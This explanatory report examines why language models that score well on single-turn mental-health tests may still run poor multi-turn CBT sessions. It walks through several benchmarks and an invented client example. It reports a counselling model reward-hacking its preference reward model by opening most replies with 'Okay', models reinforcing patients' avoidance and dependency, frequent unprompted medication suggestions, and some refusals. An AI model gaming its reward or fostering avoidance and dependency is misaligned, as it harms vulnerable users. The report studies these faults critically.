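# Why gains on single-turn mental-health tasks may not carry over to multi-turn therapeutic dialogue in language models

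## What does a therapy conversation need beyond good replies?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that write text. They learn from enormous collections of writing to predict which words come next, and their makers then train them further to answer people helpfully. More and more people use them to talk about anxiety, low mood or trouble at home. Low cost, instant availability and privacy attract these users, according to *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026).

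The simplest way to test a model for therapy is to give it one message from a distressed person and grade its reply. A model could pass that test and still conduct poor therapy, because some of what makes therapy work takes many messages. The client and therapist agree on an aim, work towards it in some order, and usually choose something for the client to try before the next session.

### How a chat model carries on a conversation

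A chat model writes each reply from the text of the conversation so far. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) of research on longer exchanges with language models, sets this out formally. If the person's messages are q₁, q₂, q₃ and the model's replies are r₁, r₂, r₃, the model draws its third reply from a probability distribution, π(r₃ | q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, q₃), which gives a likelihood to every possible reply given everything before it. The person's next message, q₄, depends partly on r₃. For example, if the model asks about sleep, the person tends to answer about sleep. Li and colleagues therefore hold that the quality of a reply depends partly on how it shapes later turns.

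In plain chat, the model has little to go on besides the text of the conversation. If client and model agreed on an aim in the second message, that agreement is just one line among many, unless a developer has added a separate memory or a written plan. The model can also use only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. Once a conversation exceeds that limit, the software has to cut the older part, summarise it or store it elsewhere.

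In this report, a turn is one message by either party, a reply is one message from the model answering one from the person, and a session is one complete therapy conversation, with a beginning, a purpose and an end. Researchers count turns in different ways. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing and training therapy chatbots, uses conversations of ten turns, or five replies. Baldo and colleagues counted 868 therapist turns in 19 transcripts of human therapy, or about 46 per transcript.

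### A session of CBT

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) addresses unhelpful thoughts and behaviour, and its sessions follow a fairly fixed order: agenda, review of last week's tasks, work on a problem, homework, summary. The Beck Institute's *Abe Therapy Session #10* (2018), an annotated role play from a CBT training centre, shows one such session. In it, Dr. Beck treats Abe, who is recovering from severe depression and looking for a job.

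After a quick check on Abe's mood and his week, Beck asks for his goal for the session. Abe names a barbecue at his daughter's house, where he will have to talk to her in-laws. They then review last week's tasks. He has done most of them but got stuck on job applications because he cannot explain two years without steady work. Beck asks whether to add that to the agenda, and they do. Abe also mentions a quarrel with a neighbour but says they need not spend time on it, so they leave it out. Beck asks which of the other two subjects should come first. The barbecue is a couple of weeks off and the applications bother Abe every day, so they start with the applications.

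Beck and Abe settle what Abe can truthfully write on the form (some construction work, volunteering at a homeless shelter) and what might stop him from filling it in. To prepare for the barbecue, Beck plays one of the in-laws so that Abe can practise the conversation. They do it twice, because the first time Abe said the right things but looked miserable. Near the end, Abe writes down the main points in his own words. His new tasks include asking a former boss for a reference, and Beck checks once more for anything that could get in the way.

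Much of this depends on what happened earlier. The job applications came up only because Beck went through the homework, and Abe's lines for the barbecue reuse what they had worked out for the form. The homework matters because CBT treats change as a kind of learning, which needs practice in the situations that cause the trouble. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Anxious and Depressed Youth*, an article on getting young clients to do their homework, gives the example of graduated exposure, in which the client faces feared situations step by step to lessen anxiety.

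Motivational interviewing (MI) is looser. Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, describe it as a way of talking about change that strengthens a person's own motivation. The counsellor guides, which they place between following the client and telling the client what to do. MI still has a direction. Routledge's listing of their textbook's contents page gives MI's four tasks as questions: "Can We Walk Together?", "Where Are We Going?", "Why Would You Go There?" and "How Will You Get There?"

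Researchers also study the therapeutic alliance across all these methods. Bordin (1979), in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, gave it three components: agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond between client and therapist. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of .278 between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy. That corresponds to about 8% of the variation in outcomes, though a correlation cannot show which one influences the other. They also point out, more relevantly for language models, that a rater can call a single response empathic but not "the alliance", because the alliance develops over the whole exchange.

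### Coherence and goal-keeping

Coherence and goal-keeping are easy to confuse. Coherence means that replies fit what either party said earlier, without contradicting it, repeating it or losing track of it. Goal-keeping means that the conversation keeps moving towards the agreed therapeutic aim.

A conversation can stay on its goal but lose coherence. Suppose a client who fears presentations mentions that a colleague called Tom makes fun of her, and ten messages later the model suggests that she rehearse in front of Tom. The session is still about presentations and has produced a practice task, but the task doesn't account for what she said about Tom. The opposite problem, in which every reply fits the message before it but the conversation makes no progress toward its goal, is harder to notice. The worked example below shows this second problem.

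Sometimes one fault damages both. *Steering the Compass* (2026), a study of language models as CBT counsellors, describes replies that stall the session by returning to events, thoughts and feelings the client has already explained. It also describes replies that skip a necessary stage or pursue several therapeutic aims at once. The evidence is a qualitative comparison of sample replies, so it shows what the faults look like but not how often they occur.

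### Ten good replies and a failed session

Lena, an invented client, avoids giving presentations at work but has one to give in two weeks. Last week she agreed to note down every time she avoided speaking. In today's session with the model, she agrees to work on presentations and to finish by choosing one small practice task, such as a two-minute update to two colleagues she trusts. A rater scores each of the model's replies out of 5 for warmth, accuracy and fit with the message it answers.

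| Reply | Lena's message | The reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She has had a rough week | Welcome, and a question about her mood compared with last week | 5 |
| 2 | A bit lower; she wants to stop dodging presentations | Proposal to work on that today and end with a small practice task; she accepts | 5 |
| 3 | Her notes show three occasions when she got out of speaking | Praise for keeping the notes; a question about what went through her mind the last time | 4 |
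| 4 | "They'll see I have no idea what I'm doing" | Plain account of how that thought feeds the fear and the avoidance; a question about the evidence for it | 5 |
| 5 | Her last talk went fine, but she lay awake all night before it | Remark that the good talk counts against the thought; sympathy, and a question about her sleep | 4 |
| 6 | She gets four or five hours most nights | Correct explanation of how worry keeps people awake; advice to get up at a fixed time | 5 |
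| 7 | Her boss sends emails at eleven at night | Sympathy; a suggestion to leave the phone in another room | 4 |
| 8 | The boss would take offence, and criticised her in public last month | Acknowledgement of how humiliating that was; a question about what she wishes she had said | 5 |
| 9 | She would have asked to discuss it in private | A short, polite sentence she could use, if she wants to | 5 |
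| 10 | That helps, and she has to go | Accurate summary of the poor sleep, the late emails and the boss; good wishes for the week | 4 |

The average is 4.6. A check of the five session parts gives a different picture.

| Required part | Delivered? |
|---|---|
| Agenda | Yes, in reply 2 |
| Review of last week's homework | Yes, in reply 3 |
| Work on one problem | No: begun in replies 3 to 5, then dropped |
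| Homework | No: some advice about sleep and the phone, but no practice task |
| Summary | Yes, in reply 10, though presentations are missing from it |

Lena's conversation was kind and sensible, but she leaves it with nothing to practise for her presentation in two weeks. It is hard to say which reply went wrong. The conversation changed direction with the question about sleep in reply 5, but most people would ask that question, and a rater who had read everything up to that point would have little reason to mark it down.

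Li and colleagues define the value of a conversation as the sum of the values of its turns, but they don't specify how to value each turn. Using the scores in the table, Lena's session totals 46 points out of 50. But if a turn's value is the progress she makes towards giving her presentation, almost everything after reply 5 adds nothing.

### A bad reply, a missing part, and drift

Small changes to the example separate three failures that a single verdict of "poor session" would lump together.

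Suppose reply 6 had brushed Lena off, telling her that everybody gets nervous and she should stop worrying. It scores 1. But the next reply apologises and returns to the presentation, and the session goes on to set the practice task and sum up. This is an isolated bad reply. If the other nine scores stay as they were, the average falls to 4.2, while the session now contains all five parts. Ranked by average reply, the session that helped Lena comes out below the one that didn't. (Some single replies are dangerous enough to outweigh everything around them, and an average hides those too.)

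Suppose that all ten replies stay on presentations but none sets the required practice task. A rater who reads the whole conversation might take a point off reply 10, the last chance to set the task, but a rater who sees only Lena's goodbye and the answer to it has no grounds to. Raters can identify an omission only by checking the session against a list of what it should have contained. Clinical researchers keep such lists. In *The Kids FACE FEARS Pragmatic Randomized Trial*, a study of CBT for anxious children, therapists ticked off what each session had covered after it ended, including review of old homework and assignment of new homework.

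Real models also leave out parts of a session. Huang and colleagues had CBT-trained clinicians rate whole conversations between Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, and a simulated patient played by a second language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.38 for interpersonal effectiveness, 0.26 for understanding, 0.04 for agenda and 0.01 for homework. The first two scores show that its replies were not excellent either, but it did far worse on agenda and homework. The limit of five replies does not fully explain those two low scores, because the same model reached 0.48 for agenda and 0.36 for homework in conversations of the same format after Huang and colleagues trained it on scores for whole conversations.

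Newer and larger models show a related habit. Baldo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra the opening part of real therapy transcripts and had each write the therapist's next turn. The models often kept asking questions when the client had said enough and the human therapist moved to action. They continued exercises that a human had started, but almost never taught or rehearsed a skill when they led sessions with a simulated patient. GPT 5.6 Terra was a partial exception because it often planned concrete next steps. Some of the difference may be because the human sessions were spoken and the models' were typed. Baldo and colleagues don't judge whether these patterns are good or bad.

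Drift, the third failure, is a gradual departure from the session's goal, method or role limits. Lena's session drifted from presentations to sleep to her boss. Drift often causes omissions, as it did here, but it can also occur without any. If reply 10 had given her the task of speaking to her boss, a checklist that only counts parts would have shown five out of five, even though she had made no progress toward the presentation. The check must also cover whether the parts belong to the same goal. *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised* (Miller, 2022), a scoring guide for CBT sessions, requires the therapist to follow the agenda throughout or openly discuss leaving it to earn the top mark on the agenda item.

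That last condition matters because changing the subject is sometimes right. Beck (2021), in *Problems in Structuring Sessions*, tells therapists to abandon the agenda when someone is at risk, when the client is too distressed by something else to concentrate, when pressing on would harm the relationship, or when a more urgent problem comes up. Lena's sleep might have qualified, but her session counts as drift because nobody decided to change the subject. Beck describes a client, Maria, who moves from holiday plans to her sister, her mother and her job within a minute or so. The therapist interrupts, names the four subjects and asks which one Maria most wants to work on. A similar question in reply 6 would have let Lena choose which subject to continue with.

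Not every therapist would call Lena's session a failure. Bordin observed that in some approaches, perhaps including client-centred therapy, nobody spells out the tasks and they emerge only gradually. A counsellor of that school might think Lena talked about what she needed to, and the five-part list would be the wrong way to judge such a session. But the model proposed a goal and a practice task in its second reply, and Lena accepted both, so she had reason to expect the conversation to return to them.

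## What do single-turn mental-health tests measure?

In a single-turn test, the model gives only one answer. Its task is to answer an exam question, label thoughts or symptoms, reply to one written message, or write the next reply in an existing conversation. These tests can show whether a model knows the theory, strikes the right tone and avoids obvious mistakes, but they could not have detected Lena's session drifting from presentations to sleep to her boss.

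### Exam questions

*CBT-BENCH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 220 multiple-choice questions about CBT. Some came from exams that two social work professors had set for graduate students, and hired CBT experts wrote the rest. In one question, a client thinks their partner is going to break up with them. The therapist asks what that would mean about the client, and the model must say whether the therapist is looking for an intermediate belief, a core belief or a thinking error. The answer is a core belief, a deep conviction about oneself such as being unlovable. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

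In 2024, Llama-3.1-405B answered 95.0% of this test's questions correctly and GPT-4o 94.1%, while two CBT experts averaged 90.7%. Results on other exams vary. *PsychCounsel-Bench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored above the level needed for a licence on questions based on the US National Counselor Examination. But in *Psychological Counseling Ability of Large Language Models* (2025), a group of mainstream models averaged 43% in Chinese and 36% in English on questions from a Chinese counsellors' exam. CounselingBench, described in *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), comes closer to practice, with 1,612 questions about client scenarios, including some on treatment planning.

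Zhang and colleagues warn that models may have seen much of this material during training. An exam question also leaves the model with less to do. In the example above, someone has already identified the thought worth pursuing and asked a good question about it, so the model only has to recognise why.

### Labels for thoughts and symptoms

For the second level of CBT-Bench, Zhang and colleagues took posts from an online forum and had CBT experts mark the distorted thinking and core beliefs in them. In one post, the writer's wedding has been put off because the fiancé's parents want him to build them a house first. The writer concludes, "I will always be second in his life." The experts marked all-or-nothing thinking, personalization and mind reading in this post.

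The score, F1, combines precision and recall for each label. Precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of a label that match the experts'. Recall (R) is the share of the experts' uses that the model found. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and Zhang and colleagues average it over all labels, giving common ones more weight.

When six models from 2024 labelled posts by ten types of distorted thinking, the best scored 45.3 out of 100, and two further experts who labelled the same posts scored only 49.1. On 19 detailed core beliefs, the best model scored 58.2 and the experts 54.6. Trained people often disagree about these labels, so the scores mostly measure how closely a model matches one group of annotators. Tests of symptoms also compare models with human answers, as in *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), where models judge how severe a person's depression is.

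### A reply to one message

At the third level of CBT-Bench, the model writes a reply to one client statement from a set of 156 training exercises for therapists. An expert then compares its reply with the textbook's on a scale from −2 (the textbook's is much better) to +2 (the model's is much better).

One frustrated client had promised to start a conversation with new people at an event, but only managed to say hello to one person. Llama-3.1-405B asked what had held the client back and offered to find smaller steps. The textbook reply treated the hello as real progress and suggested talking about what it was like. Llama-3.1-405B averaged −0.01, practically a tie with the textbook, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that all three models they tested lag well behind it. GPT-4o averaged −0.32 and tended to correct clients and use CBT jargon.

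*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test. It uses 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer anonymous posts. Three models answered each question, and the most upvoted therapist answer served as a fourth. One hundred mental health professionals rated the answers without knowing where they came from. Five professionals rated each of the 400 answers, for a total of 2,000 evaluations.

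| Answers from | Overall (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Specificity (1–5) | Factual consistency (1–4) | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | Flagged for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 3.70 | 1.36 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 3.53 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 1.64 | 8% |
| Therapists on the forum | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.29 | 2.92 | 2.56 | 17% |

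We can learn little about therapy from the therapists' last place, because they were writing informal forum posts, not treating anyone. Still, the test suits the use Li, Yao and colleagues have in mind, since on many support platforms people ask one question and get one answer, with little follow-up.

Ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions meant to provoke six faults, such as recommending a medication or sounding apathetic, with 20 questions for each fault. Five other practitioners then checked the replies of nine models. GPT-5 sounded judgmental in only 5% of its replies to the questions about that fault, but it suggested a specific therapy technique in 85% of cases and a specific medication in 47%.

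The 85% reflects a difference between a forum answer and a therapy session. The professionals who objected to such suggestions said that techniques need tailoring and oversight, which is a sensible worry when a model has only one post to go on. In a CBT session, though, teaching and assigning techniques is part of the job. A model trained to avoid suggesting techniques would score better on these questions but might be even less likely to give Lena her practice task.

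Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026) covered more questions with fewer raters in *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*. They describe their material as 500 counselling conversations, but for each one, nine models each saw a single user message and wrote a single reply. In one message, a user says that the world has felt unreal, like a game, since middle school, and that they now have troubling thoughts about harming others. Two co-authors with psychiatric training scored every reply from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

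The nine models, which date from 2024 and 2025, averaged 4.29 across all qualities. GPT-4o scored highest with 4.70 and Qwen-3-4B lowest with 3.60. For safety, GPT-4o averaged 4.99, so a better model could hardly score higher. Badawi and colleagues conclude that models are reliable on content but less so on emotional support, where empathy averaged 4.03. Their results support this only partly, because guidance, which they count as content, had the lowest average (3.80).

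Somewhat newer models do well too. On a *TrustMH-Bench* scale that combines comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety, GPT-5.1 scored 0.924 out of 1 for its counselling responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.947.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, especially when a model judge (a language model that rates replies against written criteria) produced them. In *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026), newer judges gave lower scores than older judges had given the same replies, particularly for empathy and active listening. Li, Yao and colleagues found that model judges gave the lowest possible toxicity rating even to answers that the professionals had flagged.

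More training on counselling questions doesn't guarantee better replies, even to single questions. *When Retrieval Helps* (Oh, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports automatic CounselBench scores for a small Gemma 4 model trained on counselling questions and answers. After training, the model's overall score fell from 4.39 to 4.15, although the share of replies flagged for medical advice also fell, from 4% to zero.

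### The next reply in an existing conversation

In the fourth kind of test, the model reads a conversation up to the user's latest message and writes the next reply. If Lena's session were a test item, the model might read everything up to her sleepless night and write its own version of reply 5.

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is one such test. It consists of 610 mental-health conversations, on subjects such as anxiety, sleep and psychiatric medication, taken from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria by physicians. Three models grade each reply against that conversation's criteria. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points, so a reply that earns 12 out of 20 gets 0.6.

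In August 2026, five models were statistically tied at the top, with scores from 0.610 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.627 for Kimi K2.6. Grok 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 scored in between. Older models scored much lower: GPT-4.1 scored 0.512 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.176. But the long improvement seems to have stalled. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591, clearly below Claude Opus 5, and Kimi K3 scored 0.568, clearly below Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.6 Sol was only slightly behind GPT-5.5. Refusals explain little of this, since Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of the 610 conversations and Claude Fable 5 refused three. Flathers and colleagues conclude that better general ability doesn't automatically bring better mental-health replies, at least on this measure.

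Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, also used existing conversations, but showed the model far less of each one. Their 366 therapy transcripts contained 7,669 therapist messages. To save money, they gave a GPT-4 model only the client's current message each time.

The study compared a version of the model that had a plain prompt with one, called LLM4CBT, that was instructed to act as a therapist, ask questions that bring out the client's automatic thoughts, and hold back solutions. A language model sorted each reply into one of five categories: question, reflection, solution, normalising (telling the client that their reaction is common) or psychoeducation (explaining how a problem works). A reply counted as a match if it fell into the same category as the human therapist's message at that point.

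The plain version matched the therapist 16.21% of the time, and LLM4CBT did so 43.38% of the time. However, 51% of the therapists' messages were questions, so a program that only asked questions would have beaten LLM4CBT. The result shows that instructions can make a model ask more and advise less, which is useful, but it gives little evidence that the model asks at the right moment. Kim and colleagues also point out that several replies can suit the same message, so a mismatch need not be a mistake.

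Some replies are impossible to get right without the earlier conversation. If a client says "I tried it twice and it made things worse", a model given only this message can't determine what the client tried or whether the therapist suggested it.

### Knowing CBT and choosing what to do

Exam questions and written replies test different abilities, and a July 2026 study compares the two directly. *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues) reports that models score up to 96% on CBT exam questions but fail to apply the theory. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small open model, scored the 96% on the 220 exam questions from CBT-Bench. In a preliminary study, human experts also rated how well replies from four small open models carried out a CBT technique.

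| Model | Exam questions correct | Experts' rating of replies (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 96.00% | 3.53 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.86% | 3.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.45% | 4.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.55% | 3.80 |

DeepSeek had the highest exam score, 96%, but its replies were rated lowest. However, only the difference between Gemma 3 and DeepSeek was statistically significant, and Gemma 3 had a more elaborate prompt. Sinha and colleagues then left DeepSeek out of their main experiment, where they studied the models' choices most closely.

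In the main experiment, the other three models held short conversations with GPT-4o-mini, which played clients based on 14 cases from filmed CBT role plays. Before each of its ten replies, the model being tested received a breakdown of the client's thoughts, emotions and behaviour. It drafted one reply that validated the client's feelings, one that asked questions to examine the thought (Socratic questioning), and one that offered another way to see the situation. It then chose one to send.

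One client claims to be the company's best employee ever and asks how someone who makes no errors could be wrong about their coworkers. Without guidance, Gemma 3 praised the client's confidence and then suggested that they might have blind spots. With guidance, it asked whether the client had ever received feedback suggesting they could improve.

GPT-OSS chose validation for 115 of 140 replies and Mistral for 90, which fits Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that all the models remain biased towards validation. Gemma 3 does not fit it, because it chose Socratic questioning 109 times. All three models rarely chose to offer another way of seeing the situation, doing so for only 15 of 420 replies.

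The study also reports that the guidance had an effect of only about 1.2% to 1.3%. This comes from a formula of its own:

F = w × Δ² / (d + ε)

Here w is the weight of the chosen kind of reply, and Δ is how much closer in meaning the guided reply is to the client's message than the unguided reply is. The guided reply's distance from the model's usual replies is d, and ε allows for variation caused by the wording of the prompt. Because Δ is squared, F is usually small. For example, if w is 0.5, Δ is 0.1 and d + ε is 0.4, then F is 0.0125, or 1.25%. This percentage is not the share of replies that the guidance changed, and it doesn't measure whether the replies got better.

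Eight reviewers with backgrounds in psychology or AI each read one ten-reply conversation per model and compared every reply with its two rejected drafts. They preferred the reply Gemma 3 had chosen in 57.5% of ratings and the one Mistral had chosen in 22.2%, but they agreed with each other barely more often than chance. Unlike an exam question with an answer key, the choice of what to do next with a client may have several defensible answers, which makes the gap between knowledge and practice hard to measure. These results also come only from small models.

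### What happens after the reply

The test message from the client who said hello to only one person mentions the promise to go to the event, so the model can respond well to the homework without having remembered it. In a session, the model would have to bring up the homework itself, as Dr. Beck did with Abe.

A fixed transcript tests some memory, because a good reply may depend on something the client said earlier. But someone else has already set the goal and asked the earlier questions, and the model never receives an answer to its own reply. Suppose two models read Lena's session up to her sleepless night. Both ask about her sleep, and both score 4. In the next reply, one would have returned to the presentation, while the other would have followed her as she turned to the late emails and her boss, but the test ends before that reply.

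Pacing is just as hard to judge from one reply. Each question LLM4CBT asks may be reasonable, but whether a client needs another depends on how many they have already answered. Baldo and colleagues saw newer models keep asking questions after the human therapist had moved on to action. Single-turn tests can only partly measure how well a model changes course. CBT-Bench tests how a model responds when a client resists a therapist's suggestion, but someone else made that suggestion, and the test doesn't show whether the model's new approach works any better.

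Li, Yao and colleagues propose extending CounselBench to conversations, either by rating each reply and combining the scores or by rating the whole session. An average of the reply scores would still hide Lena's missing practice task.

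## How do benchmarks test a whole conversation?

Researchers test models on conversations in three ways. They can score one reply at the end of a fixed transcript, score a reply at each turn of a fixed transcript, or let the model talk live with a simulated patient and score the conversation afterwards. Only the live design makes a model deal with the results of its own earlier replies.

### Fixed transcripts and live conversations

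*HealthBench-Psych* uses the first design. Every model answers the same messages, so the results are easy to compare, and other researchers can regrade the stored replies. But Flathers and colleagues themselves warn against reading scores on fixed conversations as evidence that a model is safe or effective for mental-health support.

In the second design, the model writes its own version of each therapist message in a whole therapy transcript. Kim and colleagues' test of LLM4CBT was similar, but the model was given only the client's current message. If the model also had the full conversation up to that point, such a test could show at which stage of a session it does badly. For example, it might open sessions well but fail to set homework where the therapist did.

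However, a model's mistakes don't affect the rest of the conversation, because each test point uses the original transcript. Suppose a human therapist had conducted Lena's session and, when she mentioned her sleepless night, asked what she had been afraid would happen at the talk. A model tested at that point asks about her sleep instead and scores 4. The testers discard its reply, and at the next point the model reads the therapist's question and Lena's answer about the talk. The conversation is back on presentations only because of the therapist's question.

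In the notation from the first section, a model replying to a fixed transcript draws its third reply from π(r₃ | q₁, h₁, q₂, h₂, q₃), where h₁ and h₂ are the human therapist's first two replies and q₃ is the client's answer to the therapist. In a live conversation, it draws from π(r₃ | q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, q₃), where q₃ is the patient's answer to the model. An early mistake can then affect a later reply in two ways, because the model reads its own earlier replies and the patient responds to them. Scoring a model at every point of a transcript only adds samples from the first distribution.

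Some faults also become visible only across several replies from the same model, and a grader working from a fixed transcript sees one reply at a time. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a counselling model that came to start about 60% of its replies with "Okay". They point out that one such opening is harmless but that it becomes a problem when most replies start this way.

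| Design | Who wrote the earlier replies | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply at the end of a fixed transcript | Someone else | Errors of fact, tone or safety; failure to use what the client said earlier | Where the model would have led the conversation |
| A reply at every point of a fixed transcript | Someone else | The stages of a session at which the model does badly | Mistakes that build on each other |
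| Live conversation with a simulated patient | The model itself | Drift, repetition, missing parts, recovery from a mistake | How a real client would have reacted |

In a live test, no two models have the same conversation, so a difference in scores may come partly from what the patient happened to say. The results also depend on how well another language model plays a person in distress.

### MindEval step by step

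*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) is a live test designed with clinical psychologists. One language model plays the patient, a second is the clinician under test, and a third judges the finished conversation.

The test starts with a patient profile. A program draws attributes such as age, job, sleep, conversational style and symptom severity from a large pool, with rules that prevent impossible combinations, such as a single person who lives with a spouse. One profile describes Dennis, a dental assistant who lives alone with a cat and wakes at three every night. He is cheerful with other people but worries in private. He opens up quickly but becomes guarded when he senses judgment.

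GPT-5 Chat then turns the attributes into a four-paragraph backstory, from the patient's early life to why they are seeking help now. In Dennis's backstory, his family criticised his sexuality. At work he repeatedly checks schedules and instruments, avoids tasks he is unsure about, and fears losing his job. Without backstories, the patient model kept reusing a few stock life stories.

Claude 4.5 Haiku plays the patient. Its instructions contain the profile, the backstory, a goal for the conversation and style rules, such as making one point at a time and not agreeing by default. The clinician model gets only a short description of its role and a list of facts about the patient, such as age, job, sleep and severity of symptoms. The list omits the backstory and the patient's goal, so the model has to find out what the patient wants. The model also does not get the scoring criteria.

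The patient opens with "Hello." and the two models then exchange 20 turns, counting both parties' messages, so the clinician model writes ten replies, as many as in Lena's session. Pombal and colleagues chose this length because people playing patients took about 20 minutes to complete it. The conversation stops there whether or not it has reached a natural end.

Finally, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on each of five criteria. Each clinician model talks to the same 50 patients, and its final score is the average over all criteria and conversations.

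### Scores of twelve models from 2025

Average scores ranged from 2.16 for Qwen3-4B to 3.83 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GLM-4.6 scored 3.76, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 3.68 and GPT-5 3.60. Larger models did not always do better. Gemma3 12B (3.43) scored higher than Gemma3 27B (3.35) and GPT-oss-120B (2.86).

| Criterion | What it covers | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | Correct knowledge; methods that suit the patient | 2.18 | 3.79 |
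| Ethical and professional conduct | Role limits, respect, no irrelevant tangents | 2.31 | 4.58 |
| Assessment and response | Understanding the patient and adapting to them | 2.28 | 3.67 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | Collaboration and support for the patient's independence | 2.28 | 4.03 |
| AI-specific communication quality | Natural language without repetition, stock phrases or invented details | 1.75 | 3.11 |

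All twelve models scored highest on ethical conduct and lowest on AI-specific communication. However, the judge's guidelines describe top marks as common on ethical conduct. On AI-specific communication, they describe low marks as common and top marks as very rare. Those expectations may be accurate, since psychologists helped write them, but they make it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the guidelines rather than the models' performance.

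The same problem affects the headline result, that no model averaged 4 out of 6. Pombal and colleagues conclude from this that even the best models are probably unsuitable for mental-health use. But the judge was instructed that most conversations should score between 2 and 4. Four models averaged above 4 when GPT-5 was the judge, and five did when Gemini 2.5 Pro was, led by Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 4.86. The three judges mostly agreed on which models were better, though GPT-5 came first when it judged itself and eighth when Gemini judged it. MindEval is therefore more useful for ranking models than for deciding whether any of them is good enough. The next section discusses Pombal and colleagues' comparison of the judge's ratings with those of psychologists.

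The five criteria only partly cover goal-keeping. The judge can mark a model down for irrelevant tangents or unproductive sympathy, but no criterion covers whether the session had an agenda or ended with homework. Lena's conversation might score quite well, since poor sleep is relevant to an anxious client. *TherapyGym*, by contrast, scores agenda and homework separately. Huang and colleagues ran eight models through live conversations with ten simulated patients. A Claude 3.7 judge gave a Gemini model 0.950 for understanding and 0.917 for interpersonal effectiveness, but all eight models struggled with agenda and homework.

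### Severe symptoms

About half of the 50 patients had severe depression, severe anxiety or both. Models scored up to 5% lower with these patients than with all 50. On an average score of 3.5, that is less than 0.2 points.

Comparing severe cases with the overall average understates the effect, because the average includes those cases. If half the patients are severe cases and their scores are 5% below the average, scores for the other half must be about 5% above it, so the gap between the two groups would be around 10%.

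Pombal and colleagues left imminent self-harm and threats to other people out of even the severe cases. In early trials, the models either answered such cases safely or refused to take part, so the scores hardly differed.

### Comfort, dependency and too many options

Four psychologists also commented on 60 conversations that GPT-5 Chat, Qwen3-235B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1 had with simulated patients. Their comments therefore do not cover all twelve models in the ranking.

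One psychologist wrote that "the AI kept patients in their comfort zone". This reviewer thought the models reinforced avoidance by taking away all pressure, suggesting tiny steps and discouraging patients from facing discomfort. That would be a serious fault for someone like Lena, whose problem is avoidance, because graded exposure requires her to feel some fear and speak anyway.

Another complaint was that the models encouraged dependency by giving patients all the solutions without first asking for their ideas. A third was that a model had offered four options at once to a patient with severe depression and little energy. The reviewer thought this could paralyse anyone, especially someone so depressed.

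A reader can spot the four options in a single reply, but needs to see more of the conversation to judge the other two complaints, because one small step or one ready-made solution can be exactly right. They become faults when the model never suggests a harder step or never lets the patient think of a solution. Pombal and colleagues link these habits to general training for helpfulness, which favours detailed answers and frequent reassurance.

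One reviewer also praised the models for stating their limits clearly, at their best, and leading the conversation back to the patient. Another found them often consistent, although there were no serious breakdowns in the relationship for them to repair.

### How realistic are the patients?

To check the simulated patients, Pombal and colleagues hired ten psychologists to play patients with some of the same kinds of profile in 25-minute chats with a counselling model. They took 432 messages from these chats and had GPT-5 Chat write the patient's message at the same points, once with the full MindEval instructions and once with each of three reduced versions.

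They then turned every message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. A method called t-SNE placed the embeddings on a flat map, where similar messages lie close together. The average distance from the psychologists' messages was as follows:

| Instructions to the patient model | GPT-5 Chat | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Full MindEval instructions | 40.48 | 41.47 |
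| Without the rules of style | 41.62 | 39.38 |
| Rules of style only, no profile | 48.53 | 84.41 |
| One-sentence description of the role | 63.56 | 72.09 |

The profile clearly makes the messages closer to human ones. The style rules make little difference by this measure, and for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which played the patients in the main test, the messages were slightly closer to human ones without the rules. Pombal writes in *Inside MindEval*, an article on the company's website, that the order was the same for every patient model, but the paper's figures for Haiku and Claude 4.5 Sonnet contradict this. Differences of one or two units mean little because t-SNE is designed to keep similar items together and does not preserve distances accurately. The human messages also came from psychologists acting as patients, who may not write as patients do.

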